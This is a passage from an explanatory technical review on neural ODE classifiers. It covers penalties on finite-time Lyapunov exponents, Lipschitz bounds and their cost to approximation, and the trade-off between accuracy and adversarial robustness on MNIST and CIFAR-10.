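Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise the FTLE itself. Their loss adds a multiple of the average over the training inputs of

max{λ over [0, T₁], 0.05}.

Because of the cut-off at 0.05, the penalty discourages expansion but does not reward contraction. The time T₁ determines how much of the flow the penalty covers.

When T₁ was 10, the whole integration time, the penalty lowered the time-invariant model's exponents almost equally everywhere. Solutions travelled shorter distances, but the regions the model assigned to each class stayed nearly the same because the final layer adjusted to the smaller separation. For example, if all end states move ten times closer to a single point, multiplying the final weights by ten and correcting the bias restores the same scores. The time-dependent model's boundary did not change much either.

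When the penalty covered only the early part of the flow, however, the strip of inputs with almost equal confidence in both classes widened, and part of the ridge disappeared or blurred. This happened with T₁ = 2 in the time-invariant model and T₁ = 6 in the time-dependent one, and both models still separated the data. Kuehn and Wöhrer had chosen the early period because the strongest stretching occurred there. The computation needed for the penalty's gradient also grows with the square of T₁, so covering 2 units of time takes about a twenty-fifth as much computation as covering 10.

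The paper describes the result as more robust to adversarial attack but does not test it against any attacks. A wider strip means the scores change more gradually near the boundary, which should reduce confident mistakes and could make attacked inputs easier to detect. It does not necessarily move the boundary further from the data. If the boundary stays where it was, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is as long as before.

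### What a tighter bound costs

Limiting the stretching also limits which functions a network can represent. In their approximation paper, De Marinis and colleagues study networks that consist of a linear layer, the flow map of a neural ODE and a second linear layer. With no limit on the dimension of the state, such networks have the universal approximation property, meaning that they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

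Bounding only the flow map's Lipschitz constant does not remove this property, because the outer layers can have weights as large as necessary. Fixing only the norms of the outer layers does not either, because the flow can then do the stretching. Together, the two constraints limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so it cannot approximate functions steeper than that limit. If the limit is 5, for example, the network cannot approximate f(x) = 10x. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the function rises by 10 and the network's output by at most 5, so the error is at least 2.5 at one of these points.

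They also bound the damage that the weight change Δ can do before any retraining. With the last layer's norm at 1, the output moves by at most

C × ‖Δ‖ × (e^δ − 1)/δ,

where C is the greatest length that the original state reaches and ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ. The last factor is 1 when δ = 0. With C = 10 and ‖Δ‖ = 0.1, the output can move by at most 1 for δ = 0 and 1.7 for δ = 1. A lower δ reduces the last factor but generally requires a larger Δ.

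Reducing the two-moons model's bound of 8.45 by 1 to 2 lowered accuracy, but reducing it by 0.006 or less did not. Even the tightest of these bounds, 6.45, permits more than 600-fold amplification. The loss therefore came from changing weights that the other layers depended on, not from limiting stretching too much overall. On MNIST, retraining the other layers recovered part of the accuracy lost this way.

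The effect on accuracy of guaranteeing that a model never expands distances also varies between data sets. De Marinis and colleagues tested dynamics of the form dz/dt = −Aᵀσ(Az + b), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The logarithmic norm of these dynamics is never positive, so their flow cannot increase the distance between any two points. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 97.7% for the ordinary neural ODE. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary model, and accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.006 rose from 32.1% to 41.0%.

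*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examines four image data sets in which images of different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is much larger than the usual attack budgets. A function that changes from −1 to 1 across such a gap needs a slope of only 1/r, which is the ratio m/d with m = 2 and d = 2r. Its sign gives the correct label for every image, even after any perturbation smaller than r. These data sets therefore do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness, although a particular architecture or training method may still fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This is a reason to doubt, for images, De Marinis and colleagues' view that some trade-off between accuracy and stability is inevitable.
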